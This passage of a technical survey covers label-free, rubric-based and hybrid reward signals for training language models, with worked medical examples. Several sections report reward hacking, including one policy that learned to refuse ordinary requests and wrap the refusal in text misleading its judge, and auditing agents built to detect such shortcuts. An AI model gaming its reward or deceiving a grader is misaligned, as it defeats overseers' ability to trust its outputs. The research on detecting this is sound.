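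Many tasks have no short answer to extract. He, Zuo and colleagues note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that voting needs a suitable extractor and comparison rule, which many general tasks lack. Suppose the policy writes eight letters to a worried patient. Each letter earns 1/8 if the clustering model classes them all as different in meaning, or 1 if it classes them all as equivalent. Either way the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. *MedZERO* (2026), which trains a medical model, avoids this by assigning each free-text answer to one of several listed options and counting votes for each option. A person or a model must first write those options.

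Confidence rewards work on any text, so they can score the letters. A high score means that the wording was predictable to the policy that wrote it, which may have little to do with whether the advice is good.

### Early gains without labels

TTRL trains models on the test questions without their answers. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training for some of Zuo and colleagues' models.

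| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The first three columns cover mathematics, where the gains are large. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the changes across all six main models range from -1.4 to +4.9 points.

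Label-free rewards can also come close to true labels when the training and test questions differ. Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 63.6% with true labels, 63.6% with votes and 61.2% with self-certainty. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, training with self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with true labels lowered it to 8.5%.

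Part of such gains comes from learning to produce a readable answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on grade-school word problems before training, because it mostly repeated itself, and 71.1% after training with self-certainty as the reward. This training presumably didn't teach it arithmetic. Qwen models can also improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so their gains are weak evidence that a reward favors correct answers.

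### When the vote is wrong

At the start of one TTRL run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet Gupta and Joshi report that 92% of the rewards were correct. This implies that about 87% of the rewards were correct even on questions with an incorrect label.

This can happen because wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ from each other. Suppose three of 16 responses give the same wrong number, one is correct, and the other twelve give twelve different wrong numbers. The repeated number wins the vote, so the three responses that gave it are wrongly rewarded and the correct one gets nothing. The other twelve also get nothing, as they should, so 75% of the rewards are right. If training later leads twelve of the 16 responses to give that same wrong number, and the other four are also wrong, only 25% of the rewards are right.

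The high share of correct rewards still overstates the quality of the training signal. In the early group, every response with a positive advantage is wrong, and the correct response gets the same -0.48 as the other unrewarded ones. The update from that question alone therefore pushes the model toward wrong responses and away from the correct one.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training can improve a model even when some majority answers are wrong. All questions share the same parameters, and in a large batch less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on a question comes from that question itself. The errors from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while the useful parts of the updates added up. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still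 made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

Whether the errors cancel depends on how they relate to each other. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 30% of true rewards at random, the expected direction of the update did not change, but when they flipped a similar share by a common rule based on response length, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. Self-certainty was also less accurate than voting, because it favours the same kind of response on every question. Even after a correction for length, its update's alignment with the true one (1 is perfect) was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models and 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

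Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where misconceptions are shared. A medical policy that always favours the more common disease, for example, would make related errors on many questions. True labels also did better than votes in their mathematics runs. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-response vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with true-label rewards.

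Agreement is a less reliable reward when a model picks from a short list of options, because its wrong answers are less scattered. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the same AMC mathematics problems in two formats, one with free answers and one with four options. Accuracy rose steadily with free answers, but with options it rose at first and then collapsed because different mistakes led to the same wrong letter. The gap between the share of correct rewards and the share of correct labels was 0.246 with free answers and 0.001 with options.

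Free-text diagnosis probably falls somewhere between the two. Thousands of diagnoses are possible, but for a patient with fever, a rash and rising creatinine, most wrong responses would name one of a few plausible conditions. Clustering responses by meaning would group different wordings of the same wrong diagnosis, which would increase undeserved rewards for agreement.

### Why training sharpens existing preferences

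He, Zuo and colleagues argue that every label-free reward of these kinds strengthens what the policy already prefers. Their main proof uses majority voting. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best solution to this problem multiplies the probability of each rewarded response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer has probability $p$, its new probability is

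$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.40$, the numerator is $0.40 \times 2.72 \approx 1.09$ and the denominator is $1.09 + 0.60$, so the new probability is 64%. Repeating the update gives 83%, then 93%. The calculation doesn't use the true answer, so the probability of "acute glomerulonephritis", starting at 40%, would rise just as much as that of the correct diagnosis.

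Each round measures the penalty from the previous round's policy. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the probability of the majority answer would stop rising at 64%. But even a fixed reference offers little protection at the penalty strengths developers use. With Intuitor's penalty of 0.005, the odds of the majority answer could rise by a factor of $e^{200}$.

Under the theorem, the policy ends up giving only its initial majority answer if that answer stays in the majority and gains probability at every step. Real training is slower than the formula because each round takes one small step that goes only part of the way. He, Zuo and colleagues extend the argument to the confidence rewards in an appendix.

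They also tested it directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one MATH-500 problem at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. For 22 of 25 problems, 100 passes of training made the policy more confident but didn't change whether its most likely answer was correct. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

The theorem treats each question separately, so it cannot explain how training improves answers to other questions. Wilson and colleagues point to a TTRL run in which the accuracy of a 64-response vote on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening every initial majority answer would have left the accuracy unchanged. He, Zuo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-reward response was usually wrong. Two other problems went from wrong to right. These were the same two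 that had become right when the policy trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

### A rise, then a fall

For their main experiments, He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, rewards based on majority voting matched or beat rewards based on true labels on three competition benchmarks. Accuracy later fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

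They tried different temperatures, batch sizes, penalty strengths and numbers of responses across five rewards. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and the rewards failed in different ways. A long run combining the most stable choices still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

| Reward | Failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | Scores only the final answer, so it puts less pressure on the wording |
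| Self-certainty | Slow decline | Pushes less hard than maximising probability directly |
| Sequence probability | Very short responses | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Negative token entropy | Repetition | Repeated text is easy to predict |
| Average log-probability | Repetition | Repeated text is easy to predict |

The probability of a whole response shrinks as the response gets longer, so a policy rewarded for that probability can raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes that incentive but rewards padding. For example, if a 100-token response has an average log-probability of -0.50, adding 100 repeated tokens that average -0.01 raises the overall average to about -0.26.

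The reward formula alone does not determine whether responses shrink. He, Zuo and colleagues expected averaging over length to reduce the shortening. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards that average over length, but responses still shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With rewards from real program tests, responses stayed near 5,300 tokens. The starting model was small and had learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so it had much more text to drop than a base model.

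Jin and colleagues' runs also began well. With the entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% by step 30, above the 15.4% that training with program tests reached at step 100. With self-certainty, accuracy had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. They also tried a short run of confidence training before training with program tests, but it brought no significant improvement.

### Why small sets are safer

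He, Zuo and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO-17k of different sizes, for 600 steps each and with the same batch size. Training was stable on subsets of 32 and 128 problems, but subsets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In three repeats, training collapsed every time with 512 problems and never with 32.

When the policy trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was usually wrong, it settled on wrong answers to nearly all of them, but its accuracy on the competition benchmarks still improved. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that a small set teaches the policy a few isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. Consistent with this, the policy's outputs moved less from the starting model with 32 problems than with 512. They argue that training on the 40 questions of a competition, as TTRL does, was stable for the same reason.

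In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) describes how some parameters affect all answers in the same way, for example by favouring a certain format or number. With $N$ questions, each gets only a $1/N$ share of the training that would settle its own answer. The signal from every question adds to a shared bias, so the bias does not grow more slowly as $N$ increases. A larger set therefore leaves answers undecided for longer and gives the bias more time to take over.

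In Ding's simplified model, each question has two possible answers and three responses vote. If the preferred answer starts with probability $p$, the critical number of questions is

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \,\ln\!\big(F_{\max}/F(p)\big)}, \qquad F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence, $\delta$ is the size of the random disturbance that starts the bias, and $F(p)$ is the speed at which a question settles on its own. Its maximum, $F_{\max}$, is about 0.096. With invented values of $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, collapse begins at about 900 questions if the policy starts at 62% confidence, and at about 8,000 if it starts at 73%. Above roughly 79%, the shared bias shrinks at any size.

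Ding confirmed the mechanism in a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models), where removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory did not reliably predict which runs would fail. The theory is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel, because they measured single updates in short runs, and over nine steps the errors were already building up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

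### The collapse step as a test of the starting model

Some models remain stable in label-free training much longer than others. With vote rewards on DAPO-17k, the base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed stable throughout.

He, Zuo and colleagues propose using this difference to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. They define the "model collapse step" as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on true labels. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach it. Training all seven with true labels used 5.6 times as many tokens as this test. The test also predicted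 the gains better than measuring how often 256 attempts at a problem include a correct one.

The paper says that the test needs no true labels, but the true rewards must be known to see when the vote rewards stop matching them, so a hospital would still need labelled cases. It is also unclear whether the ranking would hold for medicine, because the paper tested only seven models on one mathematics benchmark.

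### Rewards designed to last longer

Intuitor calculates self-certainty with the current policy, so the scorer changes along with the responses. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy exploited a frozen scorer near step 100, while training with the updated scorer stayed stable for 150 steps. They also note that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues saw Intuitor decline within 198 steps on Qwen2.5-7B, where responses grew longer and the highest-scoring ones were less and less often correct. Their own reward, which favours responses that call for only a small change to the parameters, held up better. For a response $y$ with $T$ tokens, its raw score is

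$$S(y) = -\sqrt{T}\;\Big\lVert \nabla_\theta \Big(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big) \Big\rVert_2$$

The norm measures the size of that change. Longer responses have smaller norms regardless of quality, about 180 at 250 tokens and 90 at 1,000. The factor $\sqrt{T}$ corrects for this. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter policy learned to write longer and longer responses and scored 0.08% on grade-school problems. The software then ranks the responses in the group by score and spaces the rewards evenly from -1 to +1.

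After training on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.5% when trained with Intuitor and 67.1% when trained with true labels. At step 10 with the smaller policy, 70.5% of the top-ranked responses and 52.7% of the bottom-ranked ones were correct, so the score is somewhat informative about correctness.

These runs were short. The main ones lasted 156 steps for the smaller policy and 66 for the larger, or about one pass through MATH at their batch sizes. He, Zuo and colleagues found that training with self-certainty or voting also gets through one pass of their larger data set without collapsing. The 198-step comparison is better evidence because it covers about three passes, but nobody has shown that the gradient-norm reward avoids a later collapse.

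Co-rewarding is meant to make the votes more reliable. In one version, a response earns a point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a reworded copy. Rewording should weaken a wrong majority that depends on one phrase in the question, but it would not correct a real misconception. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes other versions that use a slowly updated copy of the policy as a teacher. *Co-RL* (2026) instead trains two models on each other's majority labels, which can help only where their mistakes differ.

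Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilising methods that use no outside information delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. Correcting it requires outside evidence, such as a few true labels or a program that checks the votes, as in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Medicine and other subjects

Few results exist outside mathematics and code, and most come from multiple-choice tests. Fan and colleagues applied TTRL to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four medical benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. The largest gain was 6.6 points on DDXPlus, a set of diagnosis questions, and gains on the other three benchmarks ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 points. The accuracy of a vote over 16 responses did not improve, so the policy mainly became more consistent. Fan and colleagues call this a collapse, which is too strong because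 accuracy still ended above its starting point. Their own method reached 74.0%, but it uses a separate medical reward model to score each reasoning step instead of relying only on the policy's own outputs.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward raised its score on MMLU-Pro, an exam that includes law, health and economics, only from 37.7% to 37.9%. Training with true labels instead raised it to 40.3%. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the gradient-norm reward lowered MMLU-Pro scores by about four points for both policies, and true labels lowered the larger policy's score by about as much. Wen and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or dialogue.

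*Less Data Approximates More* (2026), which deals with high-stakes fields, warns that rewarding self-certainty can strengthen confidence in faulty reasoning, because self-certainty does not depend on correctness. There is also no general way to know in advance when majority votes will be trustworthy, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the lack of a formal framework for this as an obstacle.

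The hospital with ten thousand unlabelled cases could at least measure the risk before training. Experts would diagnose a random sample of a few hundred, and the developer would compare their diagnoses with the policy's majority answers to see how often the majority is wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern. If the policy keeps mistaking drug reactions for infections, those errors will add up across the batch, and training on all ten thousand cases would probably reinforce them.

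## Rubric rewards when no single answer is right

Even with a confirmed diagnosis for every case, the hospital would still have to decide how to treat each patient. Good treatment plans for the same patient can differ in content as well as wording, so an expert can't write one plan and count every departure from it as an error. The expert can instead list what a good plan should include and what it must avoid, and a rubric reward scores each plan against that list.

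### From criteria to a score

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from atomic ones, in which each criterion is a yes-or-no question. Most of the rewards below use atomic rubrics. A person or a language model writes weighted criteria for each question, and during training a judge model marks every response against them.

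Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks in two ways. The first is a weighted average,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. In the second, the judge sees all the criteria with labels such as "essential" or "optional" and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. If the only criterion is "the final answer matches the reference", the weighted average is 1 or 0. A binary reward is therefore a rubric with one criterion.

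A rubric can also penalise faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives faults negative weights and awards credit for avoiding them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Suppose the question about the kidney patient is now "What should be done?" The table shows how four plans score on an invented rubric with four weighted criteria and one penalty.

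| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the antibiotic | 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chooses an unrelated antibiotic if the infection still needs one | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Repeats the kidney blood test within days | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Asks a kidney specialist about biopsy and steroids | 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen for the fever | -4 | no | no | yes | no |
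| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GRPO advantage | | +1.49 | -0.26 | +0.09 | -1.31 |

Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys and can itself cause this disease. Plan C recommends it but still gets a positive advantage, because its other contents outweigh the penalty. Plan B, which is short but safe, gets a negative advantage. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* by giving no reward to a response that fails an essential criterion, however many optional ones it meets. If stopping the antibiotic and avoiding ibuprofen were both essential, C and D would receive a reward of 0, and the advantages for plans A to D would be +1.33, +0.61, -0.97 and -0.97.

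Another convention is to add up the signed points of every criterion that applies, as Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) do in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. The four plans would then score 12, 7, 8 and 4 points, and their GRPO advantages would be the same as in the table. With either convention, a criterion's wording has to match the sign of its weight. The paper's illustrative rubric gives -2 points to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", which would penalise a safe answer if applied literally.

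### What rubrics added in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 questions, one medical and one scientific. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both working from reference answers. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 responses per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Marking each criterion separately would take about 120 judge calls per question, while giving each response one overall score takes 16.

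The study compared rubrics with three other rewards: a plain score from 1 to 10, the same kind of score from a judge that could see the reference answer, and one generic list of criteria for all questions. Using a rubric to guide one overall score worked best. It beat the plain score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Its lead over the reference-based score was small. The generic list did worse because it missed what each question required.

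A smaller experiment separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policies were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
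| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Writing the rubrics without reference answers lowered the score from 35.9% to 32.0%. The paper says even the weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference-based score, but its lead in the table is only 0.3 points. Rubrics therefore seem most valuable to developers without reference answers, for whom they add eight points over a plain score, compared with about four points from turning existing reference answers into rubrics.

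Smaller differences may be chance. In another comparison, what appears to be the same recipe scored 37.2% with importance labels and 38.8% without them, so there is no sign that careful weighting helped. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score higher on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because that benchmark is multiple choice.

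The reference can also be a document. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) had a model write about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. The judge saw the source passage, but the policy saw only the question, so it could not get credit by copying the passage. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.7% of the available points on held-out questions and also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks. For treatment plans, the passage could come from a clinical guideline.

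### Separate marks or one verdict

Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical reason for marking criteria separately. If the judge's errors on each criterion are independent and have variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the weighted average is

$$\tau^2 \, \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}$$

For the treatment rubric, taking the penalty's weight as 4, this is $58/256 \approx 0.23$ times the variance of a single mark. Errors that affect every criterion, such as those from a grader's bias toward confident prose, don't average out.

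Dash and colleagues tested scoring each requirement separately, on tasks where a program could check exactly whether a response met the prompt's constraints. Their 56,339 training prompts contain constraints such as word limits and required phrases. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight items, and a model judge answered yes or no for each item. The reward was the share of items that got a yes. The researchers did not use the checking program in this training.

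On IFEval, a benchmark of such constraints, training with separate marks raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. A single pass-fail verdict on the whole response gave 80.8% with the smaller judge and 85.6% with the larger, so separate marks helped the weaker judge and made little difference to the stronger one. Training with the exact program reached 88.9%.

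The smaller judge was much better at marking single items than whole responses. It accepted 48% of correct whole responses and rejected 66% of incorrect ones, which gives $J = 0.14$ on the index used earlier for grading errors. For single items, the figures were 87% and 72%, which gives $J = 0.59$. Some of the apparent errors on whole responses may be reasonable objections to content that the program cannot check.

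The drawback is partial credit for failed responses. Suppose a response fails overall but meets a share $\Delta$ of its $K$ items. If item errors are independent, Dash and colleagues prove that the checklist score has a smaller mean squared error than the single verdict, measured against a strict score of 0, whenever

$$(1 - q' + J'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Here $q$ is the share of failures the judge catches when it assesses whole responses, $q'$ is the same share for single items, and $J'$ is the index for single items. With the smaller judge's figures and a checklist of six items, the condition holds for a response that meets two items but not for one that meets five. By this strict standard, checklists are therefore least accurate for responses that are nearly right, such as a treatment plan that omits only the instruction to stop the drug.

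Checklist quality mattered more than judge size. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, accuracy was 75.1% with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's and 85.9% with the true constraints. Switching to the larger judge while keeping DeepSeek-R1's checklists added only 1.6 points.

### When the policy marks its own work

Using the policy as its own judge removes the need for a second model, but training can then raise the reward either by improving the policy's responses or by making it more willing to answer "yes" when it judges them. In Dash and colleagues' run without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, a drop they attribute to more lenient judging.

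Their first safeguard is to collect several votes on each checklist item, which reduces noise. They also train the model as a judge, partly on examples with known labels and partly on its own recent responses, labelled by the votes. An item counts as met if at least 75% of its votes are "yes" and as not met if at most 37.5% are, and the software leaves out items in between. They also penalise "yes" votes on items where the votes were split and the response failed the checklist as a whole. With eight votes per item, the policy reached 77.0%.

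That is still well below the 84.2% achieved with a separate judge, although that run was longer. The protected runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would hold at step 400. The method also needs correctly labelled judging examples, which in medicine would mean more work for experts.

### When the judge marks a criterion wrongly

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the criteria leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures these failures separately. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models from different companies grades the responses against the same rubrics, and its grades are used only for evaluation.

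Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the policy had just gained credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The medical result was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

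The share of mistakes can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at exploiting the judge, because once real improvement slows, most new credit comes from chance changes in the responses and marks. But GPT-4o-mini's reward also kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

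The mistakes fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, for instance crediting "stops the antibiotic and chooses a replacement" when the plan only stops the drug. In 35%, it credited something that the response only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many mistakes of the first kind, though the paper doesn't test this.

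The paper also proposes a warning sign that needs no panel. The researchers sample responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the policy's responses meet more of the rubric's criteria even without the rubric in the prompt, and the gap shrinks. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, so it did not indicate when to stop.

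Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a normal rubric score whenever a response had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Training on health questions without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1.

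The policy exploited particular words by about step 100 but took more than 450 steps to exploit self-praise. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor responses than in good ones, so the normal score discouraged it. Features that were already more common in good responses spread sooner. The arithmetic experiments with planted checker errors showed a similar pattern.

### When the criteria leave out what matters

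Using a stronger judge did not make up for a poor rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the model it started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

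The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The treatment rubric has the same weakness, since it penalises ibuprofen but would ignore a dangerous dose of steroids. A rubric's author can list the facts a plan needs much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

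This evidence is correlational, and the judges without rubrics are also language models, which may dislike long answers more than patients or doctors do. The loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss on these grounds. This loss also casts doubt on HealthBench as an independent test, because about three quarters of the benchmark's weight also rewards the presence of content. A policy that learns to include more of everything can score higher on HealthBench while its answers get worse in ways the benchmark hardly measures.

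### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against these judges on general requests.

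Judges that scored responses directly led to reward hacking at every size up to 14 billion parameters. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the standard judge's fell. The standard judge then wrote a rubric for each request, and giving these rubrics to the largest training judge raised its agreement with the standard judge from 87.8 to 89.7 (100 is perfect), but the policies still exploited it. High agreement on a fixed set of responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge will resist exploitation during training.

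Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well with the standard judge too, but one based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to do so by refusing ordinary requests and surrounding the refusal with text that misled the judge into approving it. The researchers found this pattern in all 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the standard judge's instructions to target the pattern didn't stop it. The policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training.

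Testing with a stronger judge, even one from another company, therefore doesn't prove that a policy has improved. The length of the run also matters, because the policies' scores with the standard judge rose rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Dash and colleagues' runs with a separate judge stopped at 500 steps, too early to rule out a similar rise. Anyone who read a few dozen of the Llama policy's outputs would have noticed the problem at once.

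### Checks before and during training

Researchers can test a rubric against experts' grades before any training. Bansal and colleagues, who trained the search-query rewriter described earlier, asked experts to grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Before using the rubric, they checked that the judge's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones and ranked them as the experts had. They held back the experts' grades for this check, but the rewrites came from the same sample that had shaped the criteria, so new examples would have been a stricter test.

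Criteria with an exact value, such as a time or a number, don't need a model's opinion. Yu and colleagues have a model extract the value from the response and a program compare it with the target. The model doesn't see the target, so it can't copy it. A treatment rubric could check a drug dose this way. On tasks with images, these checks reduced the number of failed responses that earned credit. The complete method, which also includes the rule about essential criteria, beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks.

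To detect reward hacking during training, Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent that compares early and late outputs, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and measures how often it occurs. The agent sees the rubrics and the overall reward, but not how much of the reward comes from the planted bonus. It detected the hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its best version estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The main comparison included only runs with hacking, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias, while real judges have many.

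None of these checks replaces an expert who reads the final responses. Ahmadi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on heart questions with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set. Its accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 36.2% to 50.2%, which includes the effect of an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. An independent clinician rated 61% of the responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. Those ratings come from one person, but they measure safety directly, which a rubric score can't do when the rubric's author didn't anticipate the danger.

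## Hybrid rewards: gating, ranking, mixing and routing

Under Yu and colleagues' rule, a treatment plan that fails any essential criterion earns nothing, however well it scores on the rest. Developers can combine whole rewards in a similar way. Usually they pair a strict but coarse signal, such as a matching rule, with a finer one that the policy can exploit more easily, such as a reward model.

In the table below, $c$ is the result of a check (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $s$ is a score from another source.

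| Combination | Reward | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $w\,c + (1-w)\,s$ | Both signals affect every response, but neither has the last word |
| Gate | $c \times s$ | A response that fails the check earns nothing, however high its score |
| Ranking within tiers | $c$ plus a small adjustment based on $s$ | Every pass beats every failure, and $s$ only orders responses with the same result |
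| Routing | $c$ on some questions, $s$ on others | Neither signal has to judge questions it is unsuited to |

The four responses about the kidney patient show how much the choice matters. Suppose the check is exact match and the score comes from a reward model that gives higher scores to fluent, confident explanations. Response A gives the reference diagnosis tersely and clumsily and scores 2.0, while D argues elegantly for the wrong disease and scores 5.0. The scores are invented, and the sum adds the two signals. GRPO advantages are in brackets.

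| Response | Exact match | Score | Sum | Gate | Ranking within tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: acute interstitial nephritis | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 (-0.24) | 2.0 (+1.73) | 0.95 (+1.72) |
| B: drug-induced tubulointerstitial nephritis | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 (+0.72) | 0 (-0.58) | 0.04 (-0.51) |
| C: acute kidney injury | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 (-1.53) | 0 (-0.58) | -0.05 (-0.73) |
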